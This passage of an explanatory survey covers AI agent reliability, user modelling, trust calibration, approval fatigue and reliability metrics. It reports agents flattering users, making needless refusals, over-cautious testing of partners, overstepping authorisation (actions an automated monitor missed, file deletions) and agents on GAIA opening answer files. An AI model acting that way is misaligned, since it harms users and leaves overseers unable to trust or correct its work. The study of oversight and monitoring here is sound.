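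Existing checks on simulators can miss such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults, such as swapping the user's goal, dropping constraints or approving broken work. Three published sets of checks each caught five or six. Their own set caught all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the checks. Other researchers need to test it on faults they design themselves.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Participants in both τ-bench studies followed scripts, and may have caused some failures by forgetting part of a script. Tests of personalisation should instead use people booking their own trips, who would know what they wanted and could judge whether they got it.

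### Checking what the user says

An agent also has to decide how much to trust what its user says. Suppose a traveller gives the wrong hotel date 5% of the time, a mistake costs $100, and checking the date against the conference programme takes $1 worth of effort. The check saves $5 on average, so it is worth doing. It is worth almost nothing if the hotel allows free changes until the day of arrival and the traveller always reviews her bookings the night before.

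Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested such decisions in 324 scenarios covering 23 kinds of collaboration. In each scenario, a model made three consecutive decisions about an imperfect partner. Depending on the scenario, it could rely on the partner, check the partner's work, help, or take over. The instructions gave all the costs and the probabilities behind the partner's performance, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each decision.

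| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal | Chose to learn about the partner when this paid off later (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 |

Most models tested their partner too often. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to skip the test, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of all unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision. In another scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol ran it.

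Models could adjust in the right direction to evidence and still be too cautious. In one case, the best policy was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract if the partner failed. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

In 15 scenarios, a slightly more expensive first choice would show how good the partner was and save more later. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always took the cheaper first choice, although it readily paid for a test when the instructions offered one by name. An agent that always looks up dates without asking the user makes a similar trade-off, because it avoids mistakes but never learns whether the user's dates are dependable.

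Chu and Huang also gave the models exact probabilities for the partner's current reliability in 24 of the scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Like the agents in *VitaBench 2.0* that received the users' true preferences, these models needed to make better decisions as well as have better information. The task would be harder with a real user, because nobody could tell the agent the probabilities, and people change their behaviour when someone keeps checking their work.

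### Misuse of a user model

A user model can also make an agent worse, most obviously when the agent applies a preference too widely. Seven morning flights for work are weak evidence of when someone wants to leave on holiday. *MemCalib* (2026) scores how much each stored fact influences a response, to detect both over-use and under-use. An earlier test, RPEval, specifies whether each preference should dominate the answer, support it or have no effect. The usual remedy is to store the circumstances with the preference, but this slows learning. If the agent in the flight example treats work and holidays separately, it needs 14 consistent choices instead of seven, which could take an occasional traveller several years.

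An agent can remember a correct fact about a user and still make a bad decision based on it. Brown and colleagues give the example of a user with diabetes who asks an agent to buy chocolate, and they expect the agent to warn the user, ask a question or suggest an alternative. But the chocolate may be a present, and a user who is warned at every purchase may turn off the agent's memory. In Brown and colleagues' tests, 14% of the failures on decisions about whether to act were needless refusals and 9% were unsafe actions. An agent can reduce both by matching its response to the potential harm. It could buy the chocolate and briefly mention the diabetes, but it should not advise a user who feels fine to skip a prescribed pill.

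An agent that learns what pleases its user may also begin to flatter. Suppose a traveller likes quick approval of his plans and proposes a 35-minute connection at an airport where changing terminals takes an hour. A flattering agent books it and praises the schedule. He is entitled to take the risk if he understands it, so the agent should tell him how long the transfer takes and then let him choose. Developers can discourage flattery by judging agents on results as well as ratings. Ratings from simulated users need particular care, since Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated conversations more favourably than the people who had taken part in them.

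Learning about a user can compromise their privacy even when the agent makes no mistakes. The models in P-ContextBench recovered facts hidden in a single app with average scores between 76% and 95%, so an agent with access to ordinary messages and calendars could infer many things its user never chose to disclose. Deleting one message would not prevent such an inference if other records also support it. An agent often needs to store much less than it could. To book a ticket, it may need to know that the user wants no flights before nine, but not that the user takes a sick parent to treatment every morning. However, storing less makes the agent less able to adapt, because knowing the reason for a rule would help it recognize when the rule no longer applies. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists AgentDAM, a set of 246 web tasks that measures how often agents leak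 private information.

The most serious misuse is to infer permission from habit. If a user has approved 12 hotel bookings in a row, the chance that she will approve the next one is 93% by the formula from the flight example. But this only predicts an approval she has not yet given, and she may have approved the earlier bookings only because she had checked each one first. However, people who see the same request every week may stop reading it, so the agent can instead ask once whether it may book hotels under $200 a night without asking until the end of the year. If she agrees, the software should store this permission, with its limit and end date, separately from the preferences that the agent infers. The agent can then update those preferences as the evidence changes, while only the user can extend its permissions.

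## Whether users trust an agent to the right degree

A user who lets an agent book hotels without asking her relies on it, but she doesn't necessarily trust it and may just be tired of approving bookings. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controls and similar systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour, such as accepting a booking without reading it. Both differ from the agent's trustworthiness, which is how well it performs.

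### Matching trust to capability

Users can trust an agent more or less than its capability warrants. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills had too little trust and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust leads to *misuse* and distrust leads to *disuse*.

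They use three properties to describe how well trust matches capability. *Calibration* is how closely the level of trust matches capability (here it describes the user's expectations, not the agent's stated confidence). *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of the whole system.

Suppose an AI travel agent succeeds at 98% of flight bookings and 60% of visa applications. A user who gives it equal numbers of each and expects 79% of both to succeed is right on average, but she will check too many flights and too few visas. If she expects 80% for flights and 78% for visas, she knows which is riskier but still underestimates the difference. If an update raises the success rate for visas to 90%, she has to notice and adjust her expectations.

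According to Lee and See, people base their trust on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the system has achieved, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is why its designers built it. A traveller might trust an agent because it has made 12 good bookings, because she knows it compares prices on the hotels' own sites, or because its maker earns no commission. Trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile.

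Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, turn the idea into an equation. They tie trust to a *contract*, a specific result that the user expects, such as a room for the right night at under $200. Trust is appropriate when:

probability of success that the user expects = agent's actual probability of success

Users who trust an agent to the right degree still have to decide whether to check its results. Someone who correctly expects a 98% success rate should still check a $5,000 booking if that takes a minute, because the expected loss without a check is up to $100.

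### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A tester can measure reliance by comparing what users accept with what the agent got right.

| | User accepts the result | User rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Result is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Result is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Each kind of error has its own rate:

over-reliance = wrong results accepted / all wrong results

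under-reliance = right results rejected / all right results

Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 results right. One user accepts all 1,000, so her over-reliance (the share of wrong results accepted) is 100% and her under-reliance (the share of right results rejected) is zero. Another user rejects 80 of the 100 wrong results and 90 of the 900 right ones, so the rates are 20% and 10%. The first user makes the correct decision 90% of the time and the second 89%, so a tester who looked only at correct decisions would rate the first user higher, even though she never checks the results.

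Neither rate counts the user's time, so someone who redoes every task by hand can score zero on both. The over-reliance rate is also hard to estimate for a good agent, so researchers often plant errors. An agent that fails 2% of the time will fail only about twice in 100 runs.

A questionnaire is easier to run but can't replace these measurements. Xie, Bodala and colleagues, in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, had 400 people decide whether to let a simulated drone choose its own destination or spend points to control it themselves. Participants' overall trust ratings were not enough to predict whether they would delegate a new task, such as fighting a fire. Their estimates of the drone's ability and of how much risk it would take also mattered. The same software made the drone's choices for everyone, but some participants believed another person was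 flying it. They reported more trust than the others but did not always delegate more.

Users' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of their trust. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their approvals might look like growing trust when they partly reflected habit, fatigue or a deadline.

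### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users' reliance on agents changes with experience. The company analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval.

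| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

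Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. The Decoder interprets the same figures more cautiously, saying that users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more. Interruptions should rise somewhat with auto-approval, because users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens and have less need to interrupt. But the switch to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise. For it to do so, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without it, assuming that both kinds of session had equal numbers of turns and that the interruption rate for each kind stayed constant.

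Experienced users may also have harder tasks or better judgement, or may have been different from the start. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from their first week.

Users often interrupted Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

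Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did so more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study did not test whether Claude stopped at the right times. HiL-Bench checks whether questions address real gaps, but only on artificial tasks.

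Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people matching their supervision to the agent's ability. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

Claude also classified the complexity of tasks and the reasons for stopping, because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations. All the data come from one provider, and the findings on experience come from one product used mainly for programming, where people can test the results. The main limitation is that the study doesn't record whether the work users accepted was right, so it shows how much they relied on the agent but not whether they relied on it too much.

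### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Users don't approve everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A 97% approval rate also doesn't prove that they are careless, because a careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

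To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

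The company compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a second AI system checks actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers had refused. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing.

These figures come from a company justifying a change to its product. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Willison (2026) nevertheless accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still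 have got through.

In Anthropic's earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. In most of these cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. A request to "clean up" a set of code changes, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

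Other researchers have found that users dismiss prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code.

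Approving prompts without reading them can be reasonable. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and reading each prompt properly takes ten seconds. A user who reads them all spends about 2 hours 47 minutes for every dangerous command she finds. That is too long if the command would destroy an hour of her work, but not if it would delete a company's customer records.

Developers can improve this ratio by removing harmless prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several methods, including running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what its commands can affect, and approving everything that stays inside. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. If all the dangerous prompts remained, the user in the example would spend only about 27 minutes on each. But the method fails if the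 sandbox is misconfigured.

Users can also approve a plan once instead of approving every step. People seem to read plans more critically than commands, but an agent can depart from its plan. Developers who supervise programming agents tend to assume the agent will follow its plan, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

"Always Allow" also removes prompts, but it usually permits every later use of a tool. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* set a specific boundary on each such permission, so users could stop the prompts without giving the agent unlimited access.

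### Explanations and displayed confidence

People also check finished work, and agents often provide a log of their steps to help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on whether such logs help users find mistakes. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

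In the first study, participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. They did worst at calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, getting 10 of 12 attempts wrong. One participant ordering a pizza added two side dishes and checked the order by reading the agent's own log. The log listed all three items as in the cart, but the cart contained only two.

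The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, but a reasonable process can still include a mistake such as a wrong date or an overlooked discount.

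The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported its effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Effect of the new display | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the user missed an error | 0.85 |

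Participants found errors faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. Twelve participants are too few for precise estimates, but a developer who had asked only how confident users felt would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Showing users an estimated probability of success can help only if the estimate distinguishes good work from bad. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimates were overconfident and barely distinguished the two, so users who saw them would trust the agent too much and still not know which results to check.

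The wording of a recommendation can also influence users, whether or not the recommendation is accurate. Lee and See describe research in which "You should definitely do this" appealed to people with dominant personalities, and "Perhaps you should do this" to more submissive people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs that an answer was accurate. It also cites evidence that people place more trust in models that flatter them.

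### Visible and silent failures

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a programming agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks. On others it contained either a *silent defect*, which passed the automatic checks, or a defect that made the checks fail visibly. The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze and heart activity, and asked them how confident they were.

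Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Reminders to pay attention might therefore not be enough, because users also need to know which test would reveal the problem.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people and heard how an AI's successes and failures changed the way they checked its work. One participant reviewed an AI system's output at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews don't show how long such changes last.

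A visible failure can also make people trust a system too little. Xie and colleagues note earlier research in which people tolerated mistakes less from automated systems than from other people, and lost trust sharply when they noticed one. An agent that makes an obvious mistake on its first day may therefore lose a user it would have served well, while an agent that makes the same mistake unnoticed keeps the user's trust.

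Even a user who learns perfectly from what she sees will trust an agent too much if most of its failures go unnoticed. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of runs, but the user notices only one failure in five. She sees failures on 2% of runs and concludes that the agent succeeds 98% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. More experience will make her more confident in the 98% figure unless she sometimes checks work that looks fine.

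### When a better agent lets more errors through

*Complacency* is a loss of vigilance that comes from relying on a system that usually works. It can cancel the benefit of a more reliable agent.

| | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 5% | 2% |
| Failures that the user catches | 80% | 20% |
| Runs with an undetected failure | 1% | 1.6% |

The improved agent fails 60% less often, but the number of undetected failures rises by 60%. To keep undetected failures at 1% of runs, the user would have to catch half of the improved agent's failures.

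The danger is greatest when the user starts out careful, because someone who already checks very little has little vigilance to lose. If a user caught 17% of failures at first and later 5%, as in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the share she missed would rise only from 83% to 95%. An agent that failed 13% less often would make up for this.

Users who check less aren't always complacent, either. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 80% of failures, and each undetected failure costs $40. When the agent fails 5% of the time, a check saves $1.60 on average, so it is worth doing. If the agent improves and fails only 2% of the time, a check saves just $0.64, so the user should stop checking. Undetected failures then rise from 1% of runs to 2%, but the expected cost per run falls from $1.40 to $0.80. If an undetected failure cost $400, a check would save $6.40 even with the improved agent,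 and the user should keep checking.

Several findings support the concern that people become less vigilant. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, practitioners and interview participants described becoming less careful, and the crew of the Royal Majesty took no corrective action for a day. But the testers' decline occurred within a single session, so fatigue or haste could explain it instead of the agent's good record. The interviews rely on people's memories of their own behaviour.

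Other evidence suggests the opposite. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, and people still reject many plans. Lee and See also describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a complacency questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. So a trusting disposition is a poor predictor of who will stop checking.

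None of these studies followed the same people as their agent became more reliable. To measure complacency directly, researchers could give one group an agent that improves over several months and another group an agent that doesn't. They could then plant the same harmless errors in both agents' work and record how many each group catches. They would have to keep these errors rare, since users who found one every day would have good reason to stay alert.

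## Measuring the whole agent and setting a requirement

An operator who can't count on people to stay alert needs to know, before an agent starts work, how often it will fail and how badly. The operator can't work this out from a success rate alone, or from a single score for consistency, confidence or asking questions. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues measured several of these properties in the same agents.

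### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from safety-critical engineering. Nuclear regulators, for example, set response times for the computers in reactors, and aviation regulators require tests of sensors under extreme temperatures and vibration. The researchers defined twelve measures within the four dimensions and scored each measure from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

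| Dimension | Measure | What the tester examines |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | How often each kind of action occurs in each run |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail |
| | Environment | Success when data formats and tool names change |
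| | Wording | Success when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes have higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

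Each robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.90.

Princeton University's *Methodology* defines overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier measure alone. It keeps safety separate so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare but serious harm.

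The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The other is a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Developers have since replaced the newest of them.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also used GPT-4o to write five new versions of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments of hurried typing. In other tests, they made tools fail or changed date formats and field names. After each run, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and used GPT-4o to check the record for broken rules.

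### What improved and what did not

Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Part of this contrast comes from the scale. Twelve of the 15 agents, including the three least accurate, score above 0.9 for robustness, so they have little room to improve on that measure. The lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents in Princeton's tracker show how agents differ.

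| | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the gap in overall reliability, and it can rise even if an agent gets no better at recognizing its own failures. If an agent reports 90% confidence on every run and its success rate rises from 20% to 80%, its predictability score rises from 0.35 to 0.83, although its confidence still can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. The overall score therefore partly reflects accuracy, and the evidence for progress in consistency and robustness is weaker than the score suggests.

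Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeded on 80.0% of runs, but its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Its confidence would therefore give an operator almost no help in choosing which results to check.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Smaller models may also score well partly because they fail the same tasks every time. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, while one with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.71.

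Costs varied more on open-ended work. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, an earlier set of results, agents scored 0.54 to 0.69 for consistency in resource use, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 on the airline tasks. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average, so a run that costs $2 on average could easily cost $1 or $3.

### Rewording and tool faults

In Princeton's tracker, agents kept 97% of their normal success rate on average when tools failed, but only 86% when requests were reworded. Rewording lowered success most on GAIA, where a slight misreading can send an agent on a completely different web search. An airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often doesn't change the result.

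The comparison is less fair than it looks. The researchers set faults to occur in 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive attempts. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. In a run with ten calls, the agent has a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault, compared with 89% without the retries.

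The rewordings may also have changed how hard a task was. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. Other versions could have lost a detail, and the filter the researchers describe removed only formatting errors and very short texts. The finding that agents are sensitive to wording is still useful, but the study doesn't show that they handle frequent tool faults well.

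### A formula that counted unanimous tasks

The preprint's formula for consistent outcomes had a mistake. For each task, it divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate and subtracted the answer from 1:

consistency = 1 − (sample variance) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the observed success rate. With *K* runs that each count as 1 or 0, the sample variance equals *p*(1 − *p*) × *K*/(*K* − 1). Dividing it by *p*(1 − *p*) therefore gives *K*/(*K* − 1) for every task with both successes and failures, whatever their proportion. With five runs that is 1.25, so the formula gives −0.25, which the software changed to zero.

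| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The old score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The published results confirm this, since each of the 13 outcome scores in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* matches a whole number of tasks out of 26. The best score, 0.77, is 20 tasks, and the worst, 0.31, is eight.

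Four readers reported the mistake, and the researchers replaced the formula with (2*p* − 1)². Old and new scores can't be compared, because part of any rise comes from the correction. The new formula also gives inconsistent agents scores that are too high when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score zero, but chance variation in the observed rate raises the average score to 0.20 with five runs and 0.05 with 20.

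### Weights and minimum scores

Under the current weights, agreement between outcomes and consistent use of resources each make up one ninth of overall reliability. A firm that pays invoices would probably care far more about the first. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, objects that the right weights depend on how the agent is used and that the researchers give no method for choosing them. It recommends basing the weights on whether people can reverse the agent's actions, whether anyone supervises it, and how much is at stake. It also points out that related measures may count the same strength twice.

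Rabanser and colleagues agree that users may change the weights or leave measures out. Someone who wants an agent to propose advertising slogans, for instance, would not want the same five every time. But any average lets a strength make up for an unrelated weakness. An agent that scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.65 for predictability has the same average as one that scores 0.85 on all three. If a firm plans to send low-confidence work to a clerk, the second agent may be the only usable one. Setting a minimum for each measure that matters avoids this problem, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimums for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a test environment.

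Safety needs the same treatment. The study calculates it as:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that permanently deletes records on 2% of tasks therefore scores 0.98, the same as one that makes minor mistakes on 8% of tasks. In practice, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and the newest models broke rules less often. An operator should still count severe violations separately. People should also check a sample of the AI judge's decisions because, as PREreview notes, nobody has established how reliably it assesses harm.

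### Errors in the tests

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Princeton published scores for both sets, and two of its pages for the same model are titled *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*.

| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | All 50 tasks | 26 checked tasks |
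|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The figures for the full set come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, and those for the checked tasks come from its counterpart. When an answer key is wrong, a model that confidently solves the task is marked both wrong and overconfident, so faulty tasks distort the confidence scores as well as the accuracy. A drawback of the smaller, checked set is that each task is worth almost four percentage points.

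In GAIA, the agents could open a file that contained the correct answers, and some went directly to websites that listed them. A missing software component also made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, which would have looked like a perfectly consistent weakness of the agents. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. A firm that writes its own tests can easily make similar mistakes, but it can find them with little effort by reading the records of a few dozen successes and failures.

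Results on one kind of work also transfer poorly to another. Princeton University's *Agent*, a profile of GPT-5.5, reports overall reliability of 0.79 and consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, compared with 0.89 and 0.84 on the other.

### An account of 1,000 tasks

None of the twelve measures covers the user model. GAIA's questions have the same correct answer for every user, and the agent has no history with τ-bench's customers. The study also collects the agent's confidence only after a run, so an agent gets no credit for handing over a task it would fail. An operator has to measure the user model and the agent's decisions to hand over tasks separately, then work out their combined effect.

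Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks and would fail 200 if it attempted them all. It hands 250 to a person, including 150 it would have failed and 100 it would have completed correctly. It attempts the other 750 and gets 50 wrong. Suppose the operator then adds a user model that supplies the missing preference in 60 of the 150 tasks the agent would have failed, and the agent completes those 60 correctly. Assume that a wrong result costs $100, a hand-over costs $5, and the person always gets the task right.

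| | No hand-overs | Hand-overs | Hand-overs and a user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completes | 1,000 | 750 | 810 |
| Wrong results | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors among completed tasks | 20% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Hand-overs | 0 | 250 | 190 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $6,250 | $5,950 |

The hand-overs prevent 150 wrong results. The user model spares people 60 hand-overs but doesn't prevent any wrong results. The error rate falls only because the agent now completes more tasks.

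That benefit disappears quickly if the user model is wrong. If outdated preferences cause the agent to get six of the 60 tasks wrong, the error rate is 6.9% and the cost is $6,550, both higher than without a user model. To keep the error rate at or below 6.7%, the agent has to get at least 56 of the 60 right.

The 50 undetected failures cost $5,000, while the 100 unnecessary hand-overs cost $500. The operator should therefore try first to prevent or detect more failures, even if this causes some extra hand-overs. If each hand-over cost $60 because it needed a lawyer, the unnecessary ones would cost $6,000 and reducing them would matter more.

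### Setting the requirement

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified time under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents in general, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, the possible tasks are open-ended, and the conditions keep changing. A firm that uses an agent for one job can settle much of this itself. If the agent issues refunds, for example, the firm might count any wrong amount or recipient as a failure and limit the agent to domestic orders from the past year.

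The firm can then derive the success rate it needs from the loss it is willing to accept. Let *N* be the number of tasks a year, *L* the average cost of an undetected failure, *r* the share of failures that reviewers catch, and *B* the largest acceptable yearly loss. The highest acceptable failure rate is:

*B* / [*N* × *L* × (1 − *r*)]

Suppose the firm accepts a yearly loss of $10,000.

| Refunds a year | Cost of an undetected failure | Failures that reviewers catch | Success rate needed |
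|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $50 | None | 99% |
| 20,000 | $50 | 80% | 95% |
| 20,000 | $500 | None | 99.9% |
| 200,000 | $50 | None | 99.9% |

The requirement applies to the refunds that the agent completes, so the agent can meet it partly by handing over the difficult ones. The agent in the 1,000-task account had a 6.2% error rate, so it would miss even the 95% requirement. It would barely meet that requirement if it handed over ten more tasks, all of which it would otherwise have failed.

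Review lowers the required success rate but costs money. At $1 per refund, checking all 20,000 would cost $20,000 a year, twice the loss the firm will accept. If reviewers grow complacent and catch 20% of failures instead of 80%, the required success rate rises from 95% to 98.75%. The firm should remeasure *r* periodically by planting errors.

An average cost is a poor guide to rare disasters. If deleting the customer database would put the firm out of business, the firm should set a separate limit for that event instead of including it in *L*.

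Measurements protect people only if a bad result can stop a release. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator incidents beforehand. But OpenAI had already measured how often Operator failed to ask for confirmation, and still released it.

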